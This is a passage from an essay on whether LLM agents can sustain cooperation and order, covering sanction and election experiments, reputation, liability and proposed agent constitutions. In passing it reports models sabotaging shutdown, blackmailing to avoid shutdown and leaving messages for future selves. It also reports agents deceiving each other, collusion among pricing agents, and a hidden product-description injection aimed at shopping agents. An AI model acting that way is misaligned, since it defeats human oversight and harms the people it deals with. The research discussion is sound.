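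People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama and GPT-4o did well with hardly any punishment, even though cooperation among people decayed in Gürerk's own tests when they could only reward. None of the four models without long reasoning had any free riders, even though GPT-4o-mini spent two rounds in five in the group without sanctions. These agents may have been willing to contribute whatever the rules were, so their success does not show that rewards work.

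### When fines lower contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the effect of punishment more directly by running Herrmann and colleagues' four-player game with and without punishment, again with 20 tokens per round. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an open model family whose sizes are measured in billions of parameters (B).

| Players | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment |
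|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents already contributed a lot without punishment, so punishment had less room to raise their contributions, but that does not explain why they fell.

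Contributions may have failed to rise partly because agents often punished the wrong targets. In three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more received more punishment. Among people, some of this antisocial punishment is revenge, but how much an agent punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much punishment it had received in the round before (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). The 1.5B and 14B models already punished generous agents more in round 1, when there was nothing to avenge. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people in Boston and Copenhagen did, but its contributions did not rise either.

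The word "punishment" does not seem to explain why contributions were lower with a sanction. Teo kept the payoffs the same and called the sanction a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. The milder labels did not consistently raise contributions in any of the four model sizes tested, and "punishment" produced the highest contributions in three of them. In 15 of the 16 combinations of size and label, contributions stayed below the level without any sanction.

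The wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall, but it did affect contributions. The 14B model gave 10.7 tokens under the "punishment" wording and 5.9 under "points", a larger difference than punishment made at any model size. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction lowered contributions, but confirming this would require a test with a free sanction. The study is a working draft about one fairly old model family, and the software counted any answer it could not parse as a decision not to punish.

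### What agents put in their own rules

The agents in these experiments had to use sanctions that someone else had designed. Ostrom and her colleagues found that people did very well when they could discuss the problem and then choose their own fines. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write rules by majority vote and compared the results with those from rules found by an offline computer search, which tried many sets of rules and kept the most successful. All agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

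In the 40-round public goods game, the search found this rule: give all 10 tokens, and spend 1 token to punish anyone who gives less. Niranjani and colleagues scored groups on productivity, survival and harm, with a practical maximum of about 0.60. Groups with the imposed rule scored 0.47, groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38, and groups without rules scored 0.34.

In 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed that members should pay to punish each other. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to authorize sanctions against its own members. However, one rule the agents wrote set a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little, without specifying who would impose it.

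The imposed rule did badly when the multiplier changed. The game originally multiplied contributions by 1.5, so if all six players gave 10 tokens, each got back 15. When the multiplier fell to 0.75, each got back only 7.5 and would have done better to keep their tokens. Agents under the imposed rule kept contributing and punishing, and scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.51 for groups with no rules. Agents that could see the new multiplier adapted their rules to it.

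In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made a good rule harder to work out by not telling agents how their actions affected their payoffs. The agents shared a fishery and had to learn these effects from their own results and those of others. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and in each round they proposed a norm in ordinary language and voted on it. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

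Gupta and colleagues removed parts of this system from groups running on three of the models. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from more successful members lasted 16 rounds on average, those that could only learn lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Copying a successful neighbour may not help much in a fishery, because the agent doing best today may be overfishing.

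The experiment doesn't establish that punishment helped sustain cooperation among the LLM agents, because Gupta and colleagues switched it off only in a version whose agents followed fixed formulas. Cooperation collapsed faster without punishment in that version, but the formulas made agents copy whoever was doing well, so fines unsurprisingly influenced them.

### Managers and elections

People often leave punishment to an official. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added a manager to a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. Only the manager could see what each agent had given. Each round, it could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishments and up to another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three from an agent or gave it three. Agents were prompted to maximize their total earnings.

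Without a manager or any communication, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every round, Grok 3 did so in 16 percent of rounds, and Qwen Plus never did. With a manager, Grok's rate rose to 100 percent and Qwen's to between 56 and 76 percent. Most of this improvement probably came from talking, though Seyedin and colleagues attribute it to enforcement. The groups with managers could also talk, and in a separate test without managers, talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent. Talking also produced most of the improvement among the people in Ahn and colleagues' experiment.

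These figures are also rough. Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation, so Claude scored 100 percent while contributing an average of only 10 of its 20 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96 percent of rounds in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another with apparently identical conditions.

A better test of enforcement used groups drawn from five models, whose agents could talk with or without an elected manager. With a manager, all six mixtures cooperated in at least 99 percent of cases. Without one, cooperation hardly changed in the mixture that excluded Qwen, but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. Where Qwen and Grok were both present, they drifted towards giving nothing. But four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. An enforcer therefore seems to help mainly when a group has more than one determined free rider.

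The agents could vote the manager out every five rounds, but they hardly ever did. Groups that ran on a single model kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 4 of 48. The opposition usually split its votes. With five voters, a manager that votes for itself and has one ally wins if the other three each choose someone different. A pirate crew could remove its captain more easily because it only had to agree that he should go.

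When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, agents campaigned harder for it. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals in return for votes. With a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so too, and only GPT-4o never did. The parties kept just 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could follow to the end. Hobbes would have expected this of promises that nobody enforces, though Hume's farmers might have learned to keep more of them over more rounds.

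Hiding who had imposed a punishment also made some agents less honest about what they would contribute. None of Grok's messages were deceptive when everyone could see the punishments, but 4.3 percent were when punishment was anonymous. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 0 to 2.4 percent. About 21 percent of Qwen's messages were deceptive in both conditions. With five runs per condition and no estimate of random variation, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

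A leader may be useful even without the power to punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim, the shared fishery from the previous section. Candidates proposed a policy for the lake. The winner saw everyone's true catch and reported on it, but could lie. Each agent still decided privately how much to take. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 percent and its survival time by 128.6 percent. The experiment is fairly close to one that Duffy and Kim had suggested, in which the leader could only recommend a level of defence.

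According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, earlier LLM simulations had never given one agent the right to seize everything left in a common pool, so they could not show whether such an agent would behave like Olson's stationary bandit.

### Laws that carry themselves out

Ordinary laws need officials to apply them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* avoids this by having agents write laws as short computer programs. The setting is again GovSim's lake, with five agents that each need 7 fish per round. An agent can propose a law that limits catches, imposes penalties, moves savings between agents or expels a member. Software tests the law and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the program runs automatically in every later round, so no agent has to give up anything to enforce it.

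The experiment used eight models, with 40 runs in each condition. A run counted as a success if the group reached the last round and nobody starved, even if it had expelled someone.

| State of the lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance is large but could be due to chance. The probability of a difference at least this big arising by chance was 3.5 percent for this comparison alone, and 21 percent after adjusting for all six comparisons.

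In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 fish per round, enough for only four agents. Agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Across all three versions, 35 percent of proposed laws that limited catches passed, compared with 1.6 percent of those whose preview named someone to be expelled. Many of these expulsion proposals also went further than necessary. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to expel would have expelled at least two at once, and only one of the 91 passed.

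Agents' votes also depended on how the law was presented. In a separate test, agents approved a law 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel at once, and 55 percent of the time when the same law would expel an agent only in a later round and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons or described it in some way, so most had noticed it. Changing a single sentence in the prompt had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent of agents accepted their own expulsion after reading that they had a duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading that they should look after their own interests.

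Two changes to the harshest version raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. One was to let the agents reason for longer, after which they proposed and approved more expulsions. The other was to give the group a treasury of 100 fish. Five agents need 35 fish per round and the depleted lake provides 28, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for 14 rounds. With a treasury, agents mostly stopped proposing expulsions and shared out the savings instead, which fits Hirshleifer's survival condition.

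Letting one agent pass laws without a vote had a smaller effect. Success rose to 15 percent, which could again be chance, even though every proposed expulsion now took effect. That agent passed slightly fewer laws than the voters had, so its power to pass them alone was of limited use.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. In the game based on Gürerk's experiment, Llama gave more than three times as much as the reasoning model o1-mini under identical rules. But longer reasoning helped the agents that wrote laws, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, lasted longest in Gupta and colleagues' richer fishery, so better reasoning does not seem to make agents selfish in general. Differences between the games may explain these results. A selfish agent that reasons carefully will give nothing in a public goods game, but in a failing fishery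 it may also realize that it will soon starve.

Prompts and training matter too. Seyedin and colleagues told agents to maximize their earnings, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal and asked them to justify their decisions. Teo's agents could reply only with numbers, so they could not reason in writing. Teo also found that models made higher first contributions after being trained to follow instructions. Such training may incline models to be generous before any institution influences them.

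Agents also differ in how much they learn during a game. For punishment to work as it did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a player who loses tokens has to give more next time. Köster's agents changed in this way because their training adjusted them after each reward or loss. An LLM agent can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and it may make little use of that record. When Teo told the 32B model what the others would give, it matched them about as closely as people do. But over ten rounds without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly on average. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32B model still contributed in almost every test.

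Finally, a fine deters only a player that wants to keep its tokens. A student can spend her winnings, and reinforcement learning uses rewards to shape an agent's behaviour. For an LLM agent, tokens are numbers in a text, which it may or may not treat as valuable. Many of Teo's agents gave away at least half their tokens without any threat, so they were probably not trying hard to keep them. Yet a salary of 5 tokens was enough to start other models bargaining for votes, and Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped helping each other once they no longer needed energy to continue. Agents that pursue payoffs are more likely to free ride, but they may also be easier to govern by fines. o1-mini's stated reasons for giving nothing in the group without sanctions included the lack of enforcement.

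## Which human explanations carry over to artificial agents?

Fines and elections helped some agents and not others, and developers replace models so often that a result for one may not hold for the next. It may be more useful to work out what each explanation of order requires, then check whether a population of agents has it. The table does this for the kind of agents companies mostly build now.

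| Explanation | What it requires | Do artificial agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Memory and an expected future | Only if their operators provide them |
| Reputation | Identities that are costly to replace | Mostly not |
| Deterrence | Something to lose | Their owners do, but the agents may not |
| Stable anarchy | Weak returns to attack, and enough income to survive | Doubtful, since one attack can work on many systems |
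| Shared values | Socialization | Partly, through training |
| Convention | Signals that everyone can see | Often, though outsiders may forge them |

### Memory, and something to lose

An LLM agent remembers only what is in its prompt and in files that its operator can edit or delete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that agents may also manage their own memories. An agent might gain by not recording something such as a threat, which has no effect on an agent that doesn't know about it. It might also leave messages for its later selves, as Anthropic's model Claude tried to do in a safety test when it expected to lose its memory.

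An agent that a company deletes after one task has no future dealings to protect, so its δ is zero, but the company's δ may be close to 1. Repeated dealings can therefore keep order between companies whose agents last only minutes, provided that each agent serves its company's long-term interest and the others know which company it belongs to.

Deterrence raises a similar problem, because Hobbes relied on the fear of death, and deleting one copy of a program takes little away from anybody while other copies are running. Some models do act as if they had something to lose. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off, and Claude tended to blackmail people who seemed to be trying to shut it down. But the threat of shutdown is an unpromising basis for order, because an agent that will do a lot to avoid being switched off has a reason to resist any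 enforcer, including its owner. Hobbes accepted that a subject may resist even a lawful sovereign who comes to kill him.

### Returns to attack

In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. This condition may not hold for artificial agents, because a single flaw in shared software exposes everyone who runs it, whereas a burglar has to break into each house separately. *Governance by Design* (Ruan 2026) describes two such cases. One breach exposed 1.5 million access keys belonging to agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another attack spread 1,184 malicious add-ons through OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents on the internet. Attackers can also use stolen keys and computing power to support their next attack, as they can use captured land in Hirshleifer's model.

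This suggests high decisiveness, but defenders can copy too. Once someone has repaired a flaw, every user can easily install the repair. Decisiveness depends a lot on who finds the flaw first, so it may vary considerably between kinds of software.

### Training and public signals

Training resembles socialization in some ways. A model first learns to predict text people have written, then developers adjust it towards answers that human judges prefer or that fit a set of written principles. This lets a developer give the same values to millions of copies at once, which no school or family can do.

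But Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what the resulting agent is pursuing. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Wrong's objection to Parsons seems to apply here too, since a model may learn a norm and still break it. Agents from different developers may also have learned different norms, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

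Conventions look easier to carry over, because agents can read a published rule in a moment and copies of one model will probably interpret it in the same way. But agents also need to know that the others have read the same rule, and they need a way to check that it comes from a genuine authority. Otherwise, a forged rule could mislead them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which a product description contains a hidden line telling shopping agents that they must buy the product.

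### The price of a new name

Suppose an agent cheats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9. It gains 2 today. If everyone recognizes it from then on, it loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. But if it can return tomorrow under a new name, and others trust newcomers, it loses nothing. A new identity that costs *c* tomorrow is worth 0.9*c* today, so honesty is at least as good as cheating only if

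0.9*c* ≥ 2, or *c* ≥ 2.22

For most agents, a new identity costs no more than opening another account.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem when the internet had just made it common. In their model, people from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can see every name's full record, but anyone can freely take a new name. They found that people can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who are allowed to exploit them. With the payoffs above, an exploited newcomer gets 0 instead of 3. This loss of 3 is more than the 2.22 needed, so established players have to exploit newcomers only about 74 percent of the time. The established player gains 2 each time, so the pair together loses 1.

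The dues fall on honest newcomers as well as returning cheats. It would be fairer to trust newcomers unless an established player had cheated in the previous round, but players occasionally make mistakes, and in a large population somebody will make one in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be trusted. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of error, only about one round in 23,000 will be free of errors. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does much better than imposing dues on newcomers.

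In their model, which uses slightly different payoffs, the loss depends on how quickly the population turns over. The group loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield if a tenth of the players leave in each period, and 14 percent if a quarter leave. This is a problem for short-lived agents, because an agent that exists for a single deal is always a newcomer.

An entry fee could replace the dues, and the fee itself wastes nothing because somebody receives the money. However, an operator who cares a tenth as much about money as others do would need a fee of 22.2 to stay honest. That fee would keep out a user who expected honest dealings to be worth only 20, though one who expected 30 would still join. Friedman and Resnick also considered bonds that cheats would forfeit, but these require an authority to decide who has cheated.

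They preferred identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary can certify such an identifier without learning whose it is, much as someone can sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper without seeing the document. For artificial agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company behind them, because an owner who had used up one agent's identifier could start another copy.

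Lasting identities don't help if agents can erase or falsify the records attached to them. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Harry Pei in which record tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, though players with moderately long lives can sometimes sustain cooperation. They also ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever. Keeping all records for ever may not be best, since a few agents with long, favourable records might then attract all the business.

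Reputation may also fail suddenly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a model in which news of cheating travels through a social network. As conditions gradually worsen, the largest group that can sustain cooperation shrinks abruptly from everyone to no one. A community of agents might therefore look healthy shortly before cooperation collapses.

### When the other player is a copy

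Software agents might often have to deal with exact copies of themselves, which people rarely do. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a near-copy. If the two usually choose alike, the agent can expect cooperation when it cooperates and defection when it defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If they make the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* on average and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*). Cooperating is therefore better if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent, even without reputation, punishment or a second meeting.

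Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it, because it evaluates a choice by what the agent can expect after learning that it has made that choice. But causal decision theory rejects it, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting yields 1 or 2 more whatever the copy does. Which theory an artificial agent follows may depend on its training. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one common learning method that produces behaviour closer to the causal theory, and several others that produce behaviour closer to the evidential one.

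Copies also make the same mistakes, so order in a population of copies could be very reliable on most days and then fail everywhere at once. If 100 independent agents each have a 1 percent chance per day of selling everything in a panic, on average one will do so each day, with little effect on the market. If they are identical copies that react to the same news in the same way, there is a 1 percent chance each day that all 100 will sell. Hadfield and Koh compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made that crash worse.

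### Agents that can read each other's code

Hobbes thought that the party who performs a covenant first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. A program that can read its partner's code may have that assurance. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each program can read the other before it chooses. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both get 3. If one of them submits a different program, that person gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

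Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that differ in any detail will defect against each other even if both were meant to cooperate. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until after about 100 steps on average one simulated program cooperates unconditionally and every program further up the chain copies that choice. A player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for submitting the same program.

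Code can also help rivals disarm, which a promise alone could not do in the guns-and-butter example. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has taken a step before taking the next one. An agent might give up options by adding lines to its code that rule out certain actions.

These results depend on the code revealing what an agent will do. An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret reliably, and from a prompt that its operator can hide. Another agent could run the model to see what it does, but it would need both the model and the prompt, and it would have to be sure that its partner was actually running what it had shown. Open code also makes an agent's weaknesses easier to find, so it may help an attacker as much as a partner.

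### Who pays when an agent cheats?

When a person breaks a contract, a court usually knows whom to fine. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to give courts a party to fine when an agent breaks one. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for all its actions. Or it could treat agents as legal persons, as it treats corporations, and require them to hold their own assets, which a court could seize.

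Holding the owner responsible can deter harm even if the agent itself does not fear punishment, but the owner has to be able to control the agent. Few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and an employer is normally liable only for what employees do within their authority. The limits of an agent's authority are hard to define if its owner has told it only to "go make $1 million", an example from Hadfield and Koh. Strict liability would give owners a reason to choose safer agents and supervise them, but it might also encourage owners to run risky agents through companies with no assets.

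An agent with its own assets has the same weakness. Suppose a fraud brings in 100 and half of all frauds are detected. Only a penalty above 200 will deter it, and an agent with 50 in its account can't pay that much. Legal personhood therefore needs rules on how much money an agent must hold before it may do business of a given size.

Proposals for registering agents differ mainly in how much they attach to an agent's name. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues for a certificate of legal identity, modelled on a passport, which would recognize that a system exists without making it a legal person, as a corporation is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority. It also describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that gives companies a reason to register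 by offering legal protections for fuller registration. The European Union already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems. A passport identifies one body, but a register of agents would need a rule about whether a thousand copies count as one agent or a thousand.

### Constitutions for agents

Around 2020, some computer scientists began to treat cooperation between AI systems as a research field, borrowing many of its questions about contracts, norms and voting from economics and political science. Experiments support parts of this programme. For example, Hadfield and Koh cite a 2022 study in which learning agents cooperated more when they could write binding contracts with each other. Designs for whole agent societies are at a much earlier stage.

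Ruan's *Governance by Design* starts from Parsons's later argument that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each function into four, and each of those into four again, which gives a checklist of 64 items. By this count, the OpenClaw ecosystem had at most 19 percent of the institutions it needed. It had plenty of technical infrastructure, but almost no active governance and none of the listed items for passing on shared values.

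This paper audit identifies what is missing if Parsons's list is right, but it can't show that agents would behave better with the other 52 items. Ruan also concedes that agents may try to get around institutions instead of adopting their values, and therefore relies on economic penalties and cryptography. That is a large concession for a design based on Parsons, whose main objection to Hobbes was that fear of penalties could not explain order.

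In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) divide power among three branches. Agents propose and vote on laws, which are written as programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Software carries out the laws, and human judges decide disputes. Every agent has a human owner, who puts down a deposit and loses some of it if the agent misbehaves. The deposit deters cheating only if the expected penalty (the deposit × the fraction lost × the chance of detection) exceeds the gain. If cheating brings 100, the system detects 80 percent of it, and owners lose half the deposit when it is detected, the deposit must be above 250.

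Each agent has one vote, so an owner with many copies of an agent could outvote everyone else. The deposit is meant to prevent this, but it mainly limits this tactic to rich owners. Ruan and Zhang also calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67 to 80 percent of the disputed project's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That conclusion holds only if the briber can't gain more than the bribes cost.

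Their central claim is that if each agent is aligned with its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will behave as people want. An example by Conitzer and Oesterheld shows why this may not follow. Two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as the worse of their contributions. Each can choose a quality from 0 to 7. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own contribution is the lower one or 2 if they are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other drops to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each. The owners end up with a worthless service, even though each agent wants almost exactly what its owner wants. A constitution could prevent this by changing the payoffs, but then the good outcome would come from the rules and penalties rather than from each agent's alignment with its owner.

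Ruan and Zhang planned a good test. It would run 200 agents for 200 rounds with no rules, with rules in the prompt only, with enforceable laws, and with laws plus economic incentives and simulated human judges. A second experiment would vary the population from 50 to 1,000. In the April 2026 version of their paper, these experiments were still in progress and only small pilots were complete. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a longer working paper, combines the three branches with Parsons's functions and illustrates them with an imagined international payment. It has not gone through peer review. All three designs come from the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain with its own token, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

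Lee and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that a society of agents needs members with their own objectives, common rules, real autonomy, and enough members in lasting contact to produce patterns that nobody could predict from one agent. By this standard, no valid agent society exists yet. Moltbook has enough members, but outsiders can't tell how much of what its agents post comes from their users' instructions. The definition is useful for comparing experiments, but it makes rules part of a society. To find out whether agents can create order without a government, researchers also have to study populations that don't yet meet the definition.

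### Order among agents, at whose expense?

Customers may be better off if their suppliers' agents can't cooperate. Suppose the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the profits of two shops whose agents set prices. Keeping the agreement then means keeping prices high at the public's expense, and a δ of at least 0.5 still sustains it. A public register of agents that break their agreements would help both this cartel and honest traders.

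Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that something similar happened at German petrol stations after 2017. A company might even sell agents to competing firms because the agents are good at colluding with each other. Agents may also find ways to cooperate that people can't detect. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some AI safety methods rely on AI systems competing with each other and could fail if the systems cooperated instead.

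In a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't distinguish ordinary machines from ones that multiply faster, the faster-multiplying machines spread until the economy consists only of machines making machines and people consume nothing. Such an economy could still be orderly, with stable prices and no violence.

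One reply is that disorder among agents harms people too, as the flash crash did. Most agreements that agents keep will probably be ordinary ones, such as delivering what a customer has paid for, and an agent that could never keep an agreement would be little use to its owner. When shops' agents collude, the shops' owners receive the profits, so this is also a conflict between people. It is an old problem, and governments already have competition law to deal with it.

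Better rules may also reduce collusion. Some of the researchers who tested agents with a shared energy reserve also ran an experiment, cited by Lee and colleagues, in which strict enforcement curbed collusion in a simulated market. Forcing pricing programs to try more alternatives while they learn also seems to push prices back towards the competitive level. In both cases, someone outside the group of agents had decided that collusion was wrong and had the power to change the conditions.

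Ruan and Zhang try to secure this power by letting only people write the basic rules and judge disputes. These judges can see which programs are connected and how agents voted, but not how an agent reached its decision. The system is designed to flag agents whose votes are suspiciously alike. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it may miss a coalition that stays below the threshold for flagging. Copies of one model might also vote alike without having agreed on anything.
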